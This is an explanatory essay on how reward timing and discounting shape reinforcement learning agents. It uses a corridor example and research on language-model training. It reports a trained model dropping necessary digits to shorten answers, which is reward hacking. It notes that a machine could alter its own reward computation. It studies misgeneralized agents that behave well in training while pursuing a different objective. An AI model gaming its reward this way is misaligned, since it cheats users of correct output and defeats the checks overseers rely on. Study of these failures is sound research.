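# How the timing of rewards shapes what reinforcement learning agents pursue

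## Reward, return and the ways a reward can be spread over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right move. After the program acts, it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. A training procedure then adjusts the program to make high rewards more likely. Researchers have used this method to build expert players of backgammon and Go, to control robots, and to train the language models behind chatbots.

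Rewards differ in timing as well as size. A chess program may get a single +1 after sixty moves, while a robot that collects empty cans may get +1 for every can. Timing might affect three faults in trained agents: repeating a small rewarding act endlessly, neglecting delayed consequences, and aiming at the reward itself instead of the task. Judging whether it does requires a few definitions and careful use of the word "pursue".

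### Agents, rewards and returns

The standard definitions come from the field's main textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). The agent is the learner, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state from the environment. One example in the textbook is a can-collecting robot with two states, battery high and battery low. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, recharge. It receives a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "search when high, recharge when low".

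Sutton and Barto always treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when the circuitry is inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. They stipulate this for the model, but a real machine can violate it by changing how its own reward is computed.

Learning aims at the return, the sum of rewards from a given step onward:

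G(t) = R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1, and each further step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the next five rewards are −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2. The plain sum is 12, but the discounted return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2.

Many tasks break into episodes, such as games of chess or trips through a maze. An episode is a stretch of experience that ends when the environment resets, and rewards after the reset don't count toward actions before it. Other tasks never end, so their undiscounted return can be infinite, as it is when an agent gets +1 at every step.

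An agent in the middle of a task does not know its return yet, so many agents learn to estimate it. A value function V holds that estimate for each state. The agent can check one estimate against the next without waiting for the outcome, and the gap between them is the temporal-difference error:

δ(t) = R(t+1) + γV(S(t+1)) − V(S(t))

Sutton and Barto illustrate temporal-difference learning with a drive home, where the "reward" is elapsed minutes and there is no discounting. The driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Five minutes later, the driver reaches the car, sees that it is raining, and expects another 35 minutes. The error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10, and the driver can raise the estimate for "leaving the office" immediately. A quick stretch of highway then gives an error of −5, a slow truck +5, the last side road +3, and arrival 0. The errors add up to 13, the difference between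 the actual 43 minutes and the predicted 30. In training, the agent adjusts each estimate by a fraction of its error.

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) compares the two main ways that learning algorithms use reward. Value-based learners estimate the return of each action in each state and then mostly take the action with the highest estimate, so reward affects behaviour through the estimates. Policy-gradient learners adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return, so actions followed by high returns become more probable. These updates are noisy, so many policy-gradient methods also learn a value function as a baseline for judging whether a return is better than expected. Most of the algorithms Murphy lists for training language models are policy-gradient methods.

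### What can vary about a reward's timing

In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a designer gives a maze robot a reward of +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot never gets any faster, because a slow escape gets the same +1 as a quick one. With a reward of −1 for every step before the exit, faster escapes would get a higher return.

Different timings can also favour the same behaviour. To train a cart to balance a pole, a designer can give a reward of +1 for every step the pole stays up, or give no reward until it falls and then −1, with discounting. The best policy under both schemes is to keep the pole up as long as possible, but the learner gets feedback at every step under the first and only at failures under the second.

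Six properties of timing matter for what follows:

- Delay, the number of steps between an action and the reward it helped to earn.
- Repeatability. The can robot can earn its +1 again and again, while a maze has one exit per episode.
- Fading with familiarity. Designers sometimes add a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks as the agent tries them more.
- Dependence on past reward, as when a meal is worth less to an animal that has just eaten.
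- Withdrawal: the reward stops, but the agent can still do whatever used to earn it.
- The point at which reward stops counting, whether because the episode ends or because the training rule ignores everything after some step.

### The corridor example

A toy problem can illustrate most of these ideas. An agent starts at a point with two routes. One is a ten-step corridor to a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The other is a four-step loop back to the start that gives a reward of 1 at the end of each lap. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and there is no time limit.

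Walking straight to the goal therefore produces nine zeros and then a 10, after which the episode ends. Staying on the loop produces 0, 0, 0, 1, repeated for as long as the agent keeps walking. The agent may also lap a few times and then leave for the goal.

### Three meanings of "pursue"

Suppose a trained agent in this problem keeps circling the loop. Saying that it is pursuing the lap reward could mean that the reward makes circling optimal, that this learner ended up circling, or that the agent represents getting the reward as an aim.

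An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Given the environment, the rewards and the discount factor γ, a person can calculate such a policy without training an agent.

The behaviour an agent learns also depends on the algorithm, how the agent explores and how long it trains. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It receives −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. Sutton and Barto ran two value-based learners, Q-learning and Sarsa, both of which took a random action 10% of the time. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and a random step occasionally took it over the cliff. Sarsa's estimates account for the agent's own random steps, so it learned a longer path well away from the cliff and collected more reward per episode during training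 than Q-learning. Both learners settle on the short path if the random steps gradually die out, so an observer who inferred from Sarsa's behaviour that the reward favours detours would be wrong.

The represented aim is the hardest of the three to identify. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a goal as a representation that, unlike a habit, combines with new knowledge to redirect behaviour. Animal researchers test for this by changing the outcome. They train a rat to find water in a maze, then move the water. If the rat stops going to the old place with very little retraining, they take that as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, its behaviour looks more like habit, though both rats would have behaved the same way before the water moved.

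Artificial agents raise the same difficulty. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used mazes in which a simulated mouse earns reward for reaching cheese. On ordinary levels, going for the cheese also meant going for the corner, and the trained policies did well. On levels that separated the two, the policies that did badly at finding cheese did well on a separate score for reaching the corner, so they were still navigating competently, but to the wrong place. Training had never rewarded reaching the corner itself.

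*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves the general form of the problem. If two objectives make exactly the same policies optimal in every training situation, an agent fully competent at the unintended one also behaves perfectly in training by the intended standard. It can still do very badly by that standard in other situations, where the objectives favour different behaviour. The proof establishes that such an agent is possible and that performance in training cannot rule it out, but how often training produces one is an empirical question.

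Failure is also ambiguous, because an agent that misses its goal may have a different goal or may be acting sensibly on a false picture of its surroundings. To separate these cases, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, to decode a map of a grid world from the internal activity of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The study then compared the model's moves with the map it appeared to hold, rather than with the real grid.

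*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) doubts that even probing can settle the question. Probing assumes that the model contains a goal in a form a probe can find, but goal-directed behaviour might arise from interaction with an environment without any such internal representation. The doubt seems fair, and it applies to very simple agents as well. A value-based learner in the corridor may store only a table of expected returns, which can favour the loop without any entry that represents a lap or a reward. Saying that the agent aims at the loop would add nothing to a description of what it does.

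So a policy being optimal does not guarantee that an agent will learn it, and the agent's learned behaviour is a poor guide both to which policy was optimal and to what aim the agent represents, if it represents one at all. Whether trained agents ever aim at reward itself is disputed. That question is about represented aims and needs separate evidence.

### What summed reward can and cannot express

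Reinforcement learning rests on what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. How far this is true depends a good deal on what counts as a goal.

The hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just one fixed policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, point out that a designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent takes the action that policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. But this only works if the designer already knows the right action in every state.

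The reward usually depends only on the latest step, which makes it a Markov reward, and a reward of this kind cannot express some richer goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some sets of policies, no Markov reward makes every policy in the set optimal and every other policy worse. The paper's simplest example is the goal "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent can choose any direction but must keep to it.

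In a smaller example, an agent moves back and forth between two rooms, each with buttons 1 and 2. The designer wants it to use a different button in each room, but doesn't mind which button it uses in which room. The reward for a press in one room does not depend on what the agent does in the other, so both acceptable policies can be optimal only if the two buttons are equally good in each room. But then pressing the same button in both rooms is optimal too.

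Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly every setting they tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and some of the sets had no matching reward. The share of sets with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward whenever one exists. These results concern only optimal behaviour, because they deliberately set aside reward's effect on learning.

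Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exact conditions. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles among histories. Four conditions are the classic ones from the theory of rational choice:

- The preferences rank every pair of options, ties allowed.
- They contain no cycles.
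- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.
- For any option ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it.

If reward may depend on the whole history, these four are enough. At each step, the designer sets the reward to the change in how good the history so far is, but computing this can require remembering the entire history.

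A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth condition, and it is about time. Write u for how good a history is, and put one extra step x in front of a history h. The condition amounts to

u(x, then h) = r(x) + γ(x)·u(h)

Adding the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but it must not reverse their order. The two-button task breaks this rule because button 2 is the better choice in the second room if the agent pressed button 1 in the first, and the worse choice if it pressed button 2. One remedy is to record the earlier press in the state.

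Some attitudes to risk also violate the fifth condition. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. If the designer penalises variation in the total heavily enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. The right choice then depends on past reward, so an agent whose state omits past reward cannot follow this policy.

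Other goals do not meet the classic conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a single number cannot represent values that nobody can compare, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. Goals with a hard constraint, such as maximising one quantity while keeping the expected total of another above zero, can violate the conditions on gambles.

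Switching to another formal language does not remove every limit. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found a ranking of policies that temporal logic, a language for describing when things happen, can express but rewards based only on the latest step cannot, and another that such rewards can express but temporal logic cannot.

In Bowling and colleagues' theorem, the preferences determine the discount factor, which may differ from one step to another. The discount factor is therefore part of the goal, so two designers who write down identical rewards with different values of γ can be specifying different goals.

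## Discounting: how much a later reward counts

The value of γ alone can determine which route is best in the corridor example. A reward that arrives on the nth step has weight γ^(n−1) in the return, so the discount compounds with each step. At γ = 0.9, a reward on the tenth step counts for 39% of its undiscounted value, and one on the hundredth step for about 0.003%.

### The effective horizon

The half-life and the effective horizon describe how quickly a given γ discounts later rewards. The half-life is the number of extra steps of delay needed to halve a reward's weight, ln(0.5)/ln(γ). The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), the sum of all the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so it equals the return of an agent that gets +1 at every step forever.

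| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward on step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 0.91 |

Steps beyond the effective horizon still hold a little over a third of the total weight, so a large enough reward there can decide what the agent should do.

Discounting can also be interpreted as a risk of death. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain that an agent that discounts by γ has the same expected return as one that doesn't discount but has a 1−γ chance of dying at each step. With γ = 0.99, the second agent has a 1% chance of dying at each step and lives for 100 steps on average.

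### Solving the corridor

In the corridor example, the reward of 10 arrives on the tenth step, so walking straight to the goal has a return of 10γ⁹. The loop gives a reward of 1 on every fourth step, so circling forever has a return of γ³ + γ⁷ + γ¹¹ + …, which adds up to γ³/(1−γ⁴).

| γ | Straight to the goal | Endless laps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 3.87 | 2.12 |
| 0.99 | 9.14 | 24.6 |

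An agent could also do a few laps and then leave for the goal, but the return would be a weighted average of the two in the table, so it is never higher than the better of them. Going straight to the goal has the higher return when 10γ⁶(1−γ⁴) is greater than 1, which holds only for γ between about 0.72 and 0.97.

Below that range, the agent is short-sighted. At γ = 0.5, the distant reward of 10 is worth only 0.02, while the first lap alone is worth 0.125. Above the range, the agent gives the goal nearly its full value but still doesn't go there, because it always does better to run another lap first. At γ = 0.99, one lap followed by the goal is worth 9.75, compared with 9.14 for going immediately, and the same comparison holds after every lap.

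The two looping agents look the same to an observer but need opposite treatment. Raising γ from 0.5 to 0.9 stops the first from looping. The second agent's behaviour is already optimal for the problem as the designer wrote it, and raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 only makes the loop more attractive. Making an agent more farsighted therefore does not always prevent compulsive repetition.

### Part of the goal or a setting of the solver?

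Bowling and colleagues' theorem implies that the discount factor γ is part of the goal. In practice, people often tune γ until training works, and there is a good argument for doing so.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is, while the planning discount factor is what the algorithm uses to compute one. With a perfect model of the environment, the only reason to plan with a lower γ is to save computation. But agents usually have to estimate their model from limited data, and then a lower planning γ can produce a better policy, even when judged by the higher evaluation γ.

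The reason is overfitting, the tendency to mistake noise in a small sample for a real pattern. At γ = 0, the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward, so ties aside, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the agent believes about where its actions lead. As γ rises, those beliefs start to matter, and the set of policies that could be optimal under some belief grows. Jiang and colleagues prove that raising γ never removes a policy from this set. With ten states and two actions, the set contains at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies once γ is high enough, provided the top reward isn't available in every state. A planner choosing from a large set with little data can easily pick a policy that looks good by luck.

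To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, and set the evaluation γ to 0.99. In each environment they collected datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 random walks, each ten steps long. They estimated a model from each dataset, planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and scored the resulting policies in the true environment. On average, the best planning γ was well below 0.99 for every dataset size, and it rose as the data grew. They found a similar pattern with UCT, an algorithm that plans by simulating possible futures. A moderate planning depth did best, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

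These environments suit short horizons, though. Every action in them has an average reward between 0 and 1, so a planner that ignores the distant future can still use nearby rewards to choose between actions. In the corridor, nearby rewards are not enough. If the designer's γ is 0.9, a planner using 0.5 picks the loop instead of the goal, even with a perfect model. The theoretical guarantee doesn't rule out such losses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an evaluation γ of 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and the bound allows a planner using 0.9 to lose up to 90 of it before counting any error in the model.

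Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, work out what a lower γ does inside temporal-difference learning. Suppose the true discount factor is γₑ and the learner uses a smaller γ. Its updates are then identical to those of a learner that keeps γₑ, rescales its rewards and learning rate, and adds a penalty of λV(s)² for each state it visits, where

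λ = (γₑ − γ) / 2γ

For γₑ = 0.99, the penalty weight λ is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.49 at γ = 0.5. The penalty is a form of regularisation. It pulls value estimates towards zero, which limits how far a few unrepresentative samples can shift them.

In experiments on random 4×4 grids, Amit and colleagues found that a lower γ gave more accurate value estimates when data were scarce. It helped most when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the grid. An ordinary penalty on the size of the learned parameters did about as well in these grids. This seems important for the dispute because a designer who only wants protection from noise can sometimes get it without shortening the agent's horizon. Some designers lower γ for other reasons, for example because people hand out the rewards, or set it to 0 to guard against long-range plans.

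### The case for average reward

For tasks that never end, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, argue that γ should not define the goal at all. They would have the agent maximise its average reward per step over the long run:

r̄(π) = Σ d(s) · r(s)

The sum runs over all states, d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s when it follows policy π, and r(s) is the expected reward there.

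Their argument starts from the definition that a policy is optimal under discounting if no other policy has a higher discounted return from any state. Such a policy always exists when the agent can represent every possible policy, as it can with a small table. A neural network that covers a huge number of states cannot represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, one may do better from some states and another from others, and then the definition doesn't determine which is better.

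The designer can rank policies by weighting the states. Putting all the weight on the starting state makes the earliest rewards count most, which is odd if the agent runs forever and never returns there. The natural alternative is to weight each state by how often the agent visits it. But the weighted discounted return then equals r̄(π)/(1−γ), where r̄(π) is the policy's average reward per step, so every γ below 1 ranks the policies in the same order as average reward does.

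γ can still cause problems in existing algorithms. Q-learning and Sarsa don't maximise that weighted average, because they compare discounted values one state at a time. Naik and colleagues give the example of a repeated choice between +1 immediately and +2 after five steps. If both options return the agent to the choice after five steps, the +2 option averages 0.4 per step and the +1 option 0.2. But an agent that compares discounted values takes the +1 whenever γ is below about 0.84.

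Setting γ very close to 1 solves this in principle, because every finite environment has a critical value of γ above which a policy that is optimal under discounting also has the highest average reward. But the critical value depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know, and most algorithms that learn discounted values become unstable as γ approaches 1.

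An agent maximizing average reward would still prefer the loop to the corridor. The goal ends the episode, so over unlimited time the corridor averages 0 per step, while the loop averages 0.25. If the goal instead sent the agent back to the start to go again, the corridor would average 1 per step and become the better choice. Under discounting, it would also be better for every γ above about 0.71, with no upper limit. The far-sighted agent therefore circled the loop endlessly because it could collect the goal's reward only once but the loop's reward forever.

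A drawback of average reward is that it ignores temporary gains and losses. An agent that collects 1,000 once and then nothing has the same long-run average as one that never collects anything. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, regard discounting as problematic in environments with no inherent discounting, and point out that average-reward methods can serve as the basis for a family of criteria that don't use it.

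The two sides partly mean different things by γ. If there is a real reason to prefer earlier reward, such as a risk that the task will be cut short, γ describes a real feature of the goal. Otherwise, γ is an engineering choice, though it can still change which reward the agent pursues.

### Hyperbolic discounting

With a fixed γ, waiting doesn't change the agent's mind. If it ranks one delayed reward above another today, it will rank them the same way tomorrow, when both are a day closer. People and animals often don't behave like this. Experiments with humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons fit a different curve better, in which a reward r after a delay D has the value

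r / (1 + kD)

Here k sets how steep the discounting is. With k = 1 and delays in days, 5 now is worth 5 and 10 in three days is worth 10/4 = 2.5, so the smaller reward is worth more. If both are delayed by another ten days, they are worth 5/11 = 0.45 and 10/14 = 0.71, so the larger one is worth more. Somebody with these preferences plans to wait for the 10, then switches to the 5 once it is less than two days away. Economists and psychologists call this preference reversal. A fixed γ cannot produce it, because the larger reward is worth 2γ³ times the smaller one however far off the pair is.

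Hyperbolic discounting can be a rational response to risk. If the chance of dying per unit of time is known and constant, the right discount is exponential. If the risk is unknown, surviving a long time is evidence that it is low, so the discount per day should shrink with delay. Fedus and colleagues build on Peter Sozou's 1998 result that if the possible risks follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance of surviving to time t is exactly 1/(1+kt).

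This explains the shape of the curve better than it explains the change of mind. An agent that lowered its estimate of the risk after each safe day would not change its mind. After ten safe days, its chance of lasting three more is 11/14, so it would value the reward of 10 at 7.9 and keep waiting. The agent switches only if it starts each day with its original estimate of the risk.

Temporal-difference learning relies on the same γ at every step, so it cannot learn hyperbolic values directly. Fedus and colleagues got around this by using the fact that averaging γ^(kt) over all γ between 0 and 1 gives the hyperbolic discount 1/(1+kt). Their agent learns several value functions, each with its own γ, and computes a weighted sum of them.

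The hyperbolic agent was first tested in a small environment called Pathworld, where it makes a single choice among several paths. Path number i has length i² and a reward of i at the end, and each episode has a hidden risk of dying at every step. When the agent's discount parameter k matched the true distribution of risks, its value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, while agents with a single discount factor γ had errors from 0.57 to 2.81. The advantage shrank when the agent's assumptions about risk were wrong. Doubling k raised the error to 0.49, and when the risks came from a uniform distribution instead, the hyperbolic agent had an error of 0.235, against 0.266 for the best single γ. These errors measure how accurately an agent estimates values, which is a stricter test than whether it picks the right path. A single γ of 0.975 was enough to do that in the original version of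 the task.

The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong existing agent, in 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then trained a version that learned the same range of value functions but acted on only one, with an ordinary fixed γ, and it did nearly as well. The improvement apparently came from learning about many horizons at once, which helps the network form useful internal features. The Atari results show no sign that acting on hyperbolic preferences helped.

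Hyperbolic discounting wouldn't stop the agent from circling in the corridor either. The weights 1/(1+kt) fall so slowly that the lap rewards add up to infinity however large k is, so without a time limit, circling forever earns more than reaching a goal with any finite reward.

### Discounting in language-model training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual training set-up, each token is an action, the episode ends when the response does, and the only reward is a score for the finished response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1.

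A language model's responses have a maximum length, so the return stays finite without discounting (γ = 1), and every token's return equals the final score. At γ = 0.99, a value that suits a video game, the first token of a 1,000-token response would get only about 0.004% of the final reward. Even at γ = 0.999 it would get only 37%, and the model would have an incentive to write less. Setting γ = 1 doesn't make a model far-sighted in general, because anything that happens after the episode still doesn't count toward the return.

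Setting γ = 1 removes any reason to hurry. A model gets the same credit for a correct answer after 5,000 tokens as after 500, just as the maze robot earned the same +1 for slow escapes as for quick ones. Three groups of researchers have tried to restore some time pressure.

Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) studied multi-turn tasks in *GEM*, a collection of training environments for language-model agents. GRPO, a popular algorithm, samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Researchers often apply it to multi-turn tasks by treating the whole interaction as one action, which leaves no steps in between to discount and so fixes γ at 1. Liu and colleagues instead treated each turn as an action and used REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method that works with any γ.

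Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, to guess a hidden number from 1 to 50. After each guess, the model was told whether the number was higher or lower. The best strategy is binary search, guessing the middle of the remaining range each time. With smaller values of γ, the model's average number of turns fell towards log₂(50) ≈ 5.6, which they use as the benchmark for binary search. A perfect player would average slightly less, about 4.9 guesses, because some early guesses happen to be right. Researchers who use GRPO get a similar effect by tightening the limit on the number of turns, but they have to find a good limit for each task.

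Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, applied discounting to the reasoning that models write out before answering a maths question. Their reward was

R = γ^K · (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + a reward for correct formatting

where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They prove that, for a finite set of policies, any γ close enough to 1 favours the most accurate policies and, among those, the ones with the shortest successful responses. "Close enough" can be very close. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time and uses 1,000 tokens, while another is right 80% of the time and uses 500. The accurate policy has the higher discounted reward only if γ is above about 0.99976.

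Some of their results, with accuracy in per cent and length in tokens:

| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, discounted | Length, γ = 1 | Length, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 91.1 | 218 | 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8 | 64.6 | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5 | 24.8 | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0 | 19.3 | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9 | 35.7 | 1,060 | 708 |

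The savings are substantial, and accuracy mostly holds. But Ayoub and colleagues reported only discounted runs that matched or beat the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, so the table shows only that a suitable γ below 1 exists. When they tried a range of γ values on another model, lower values kept shortening the responses and eventually reduced accuracy. They also had to penalise large changes to the policy, because a model pushed too quickly towards brevity can stop early and lose the ability to reason. When they discounted the whole response instead of just the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model sometimes left out formatting tags or shortened its answers by dropping zeros from long numbers.

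That last detail is a small case of reward hacking caused by the discount. The designers wanted less padding, but the discount also penalized necessary digits.

Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, let the discount depend on how much the model writes. Their method cuts the reasoning into segments and estimates the chance of success at each boundary, Φ, by making the model answer immediately several times and counting how often it is right. Each segment gets credit for the final outcome plus a multiple of γ_k·Φ(after) − Φ(before). The discount factor for a segment of length L is

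γ_k = max(γ_min, 1 − (L/L_ref)(1 − γ_min))

so it falls from 1 towards a floor, γ_min, as L grows towards a reference length L_ref. Ai and colleagues set the floor at 0.9. A very short segment that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6 then adds nearly the full gain of 0.1. A long one that does the same adds only 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.04. Early on, when the chance of success is low, length costs much less: a long segment that takes Φ from 0 to 0.1 still adds 0.09.

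Across three models and five maths tests, SHAPE raised average accuracy by about 3 percentage points over GRPO and used roughly 30% fewer tokens. The discount accounts for only some of these gains, since an earlier method that rewards progress without discounting by length cut tokens by 24% on the smallest model, against 32% for SHAPE. In a more direct comparison, a version of SHAPE with γ_k fixed at 0.9 needed 13% more tokens than SHAPE on one test and 22% more on another. Lowering the floor to 0.7 made responses much shorter, but performance collapsed, apparently because the model stopped reasoning before it had solved the problem.

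Ai and colleagues also report that on hard problems, an unusual number of the GRPO-trained model's responses ran almost to the limit of 32,000 tokens, which they attribute to repetitive loops and incoherent text. SHAPE largely removed this pattern, and they credit its length-dependent discount. That explanation is doubtful because the formula barely penalizes length when the chance of success is close to zero, as it is when a model is stuck. Some other part of the method may have stopped the loops.

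## Delayed reward: how credit reaches earlier actions

At γ = 0.9, the best policy in the corridor example is to walk straight to the goal. The agent doesn't know this at first, and the only reward on that route comes on the tenth step. The agent has to work out which earlier actions helped to earn that reward, a problem known as credit assignment. Some methods solve this so slowly that the agent acts short-sightedly for a long time, whatever the discount factor.

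### One state per episode

One-step learning, the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, adjusts only the value of the state the agent has just left. It changes that value by the temporal-difference error multiplied by the learning rate, α. Suppose that all values start at 0, α is 0.5, γ is 1, and the agent walks the corridor repeatedly, ignoring the loop. On the first walk, the first nine steps have an error of 0 because they bring no reward and lead to states whose value is still 0. The tenth has an error of 10, so the value of the last state before the goal rises to 5. On the second walk, the step into that state has an error of 5, which raises the value of the state before it to 2.5. Value moves back one state per walk, so the value of the starting state stays at 0 until the tenth walk.

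| Walks completed | 1 step from goal | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps (the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.69 | 8.13 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.99 | 9.89 | 6.23 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 9.94 | 5.88 |

The first gain is also tiny. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer et al., 2018) proves that it shrinks exponentially with distance from the reward. At the start of the corridor, it is 10 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.01.

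On the second walk, the agent got no reward for reaching the last state before the goal, but the error was the same as if it had received a reward of 5 there. A state that only predicts reward can therefore reinforce the actions that lead to it, much as a click can reinforce a dog's behaviour once the dog has learned that food follows. Once the value estimates are accurate, the errors disappear, but the estimates continue to guide the agent's choices.

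### Full returns and eligibility traces

An agent can also wait until the episode ends and move every state's value towards the return that followed. In the corridor, the first walk then raises the values of all ten states to 5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a full return is correct on average but noisy, because it adds up all the random rewards along the way. A one-step update depends on only one random reward and one random transition, so it varies less, but it is biased as long as the next state's value is wrong.

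Eligibility traces are a compromise. Each state has a trace, e(s), which goes up by 1 when the agent visits the state and otherwise fades at every step:

e(s) ← γλe(s) + (1 if the agent is now in s, otherwise 0)

Each temporal-difference error then updates the value estimates of all states in proportion to their traces. The parameter λ runs from 0, which gives one-step learning, to 1, which gives learning from full returns. With λ = 0.9 and γ = 1, the first walk raises the start state's estimate to 5 × 0.9⁹ = 1.94.

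Van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues compared these methods on a grid in *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020). Their agent moved randomly right or down to the far corner, where it had a 20% chance of a reward of 1. When the first reward came, in the seventh episode, one-step learning updated only the last state, while traces with λ = 0.9 updated the whole path. As more rewards came in, one-step learning improved slowly but steadily, and traces learned faster but with more variance.

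*Directly Estimating the Variance of the λ-Return Using Temporal-Difference Methods* (2018) points out that if the agent stores a separate value for each state, λ affects only how fast it learns, not the values it finally reaches. So λ, unlike γ, is not part of the agent's goal.

### A short-sighted learner with a far-sighted objective

The agent learns the loop's value much sooner than the corridor's. The loop's reward is only four steps away, so value reaches the start after four laps, and the agent can run all four in a single episode.

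Suppose γ is 0.9, and a one-step learner with α = 0.5 has fully learned the loop's value of 2.12 but has never walked the corridor. The corridor's true value is 3.87, but the agent's estimate doesn't exceed 2.12 until the twentieth walk. If the agent picks its route at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the one with the higher estimate, it enters the corridor on about 5% of its choices. It therefore needs about 400 choices, about 380 of them laps of the loop, before it prefers the goal.

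During that time, the agent with γ = 0.9 behaves just like one with γ = 0.5. The agent with γ = 0.5 has a myopic objective under which the loop really is better, so no amount of training will make it prefer the goal. The agent with γ = 0.9 has a far-sighted objective but hasn't yet learned about the late reward. More exploration would help it, and so would learning from full returns, which takes only two walks down the corridor.

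The same thing can happen without discounting, though not in the corridor, where endless laps are optimal at γ = 1. It can happen in a task that Arjona-Medina and colleagues call Trace-Back, where an agent makes a fixed number of moves on a grid. If the agent starts by going up and then right, it loses 50 immediately and gains 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other start earns 50 immediately and nothing later. The remaining moves are random and don't affect the reward.

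With γ = 1, the first option is better, but a learner's early estimates favour the immediate 50. Q-learning with eligibility traces (λ = 0.9) took an average of 14,720 episodes to solve the task when episodes lasted six moves, and 44,017 when they lasted ten. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that learning from full returns would solve the task very quickly, so the long period of short-sighted behaviour comes from the learning rule, not the reward.

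### Moving the reward earlier

Arjona-Medina and colleagues propose RUDDER, a method that changes when the reward arrives. It trains a network with a memory to predict an episode's total reward at every step. The agent's reward for each step is the change in that prediction, which replaces the original reward at the end. If the network has learned that entering the corridor always leads to 10, its prediction jumps to 10 on the first step and stays there. The first step therefore gets the whole reward, and credit doesn't have to pass back through the later steps. On the ten-move version of Trace-Back, RUDDER needed 1,186 episodes.

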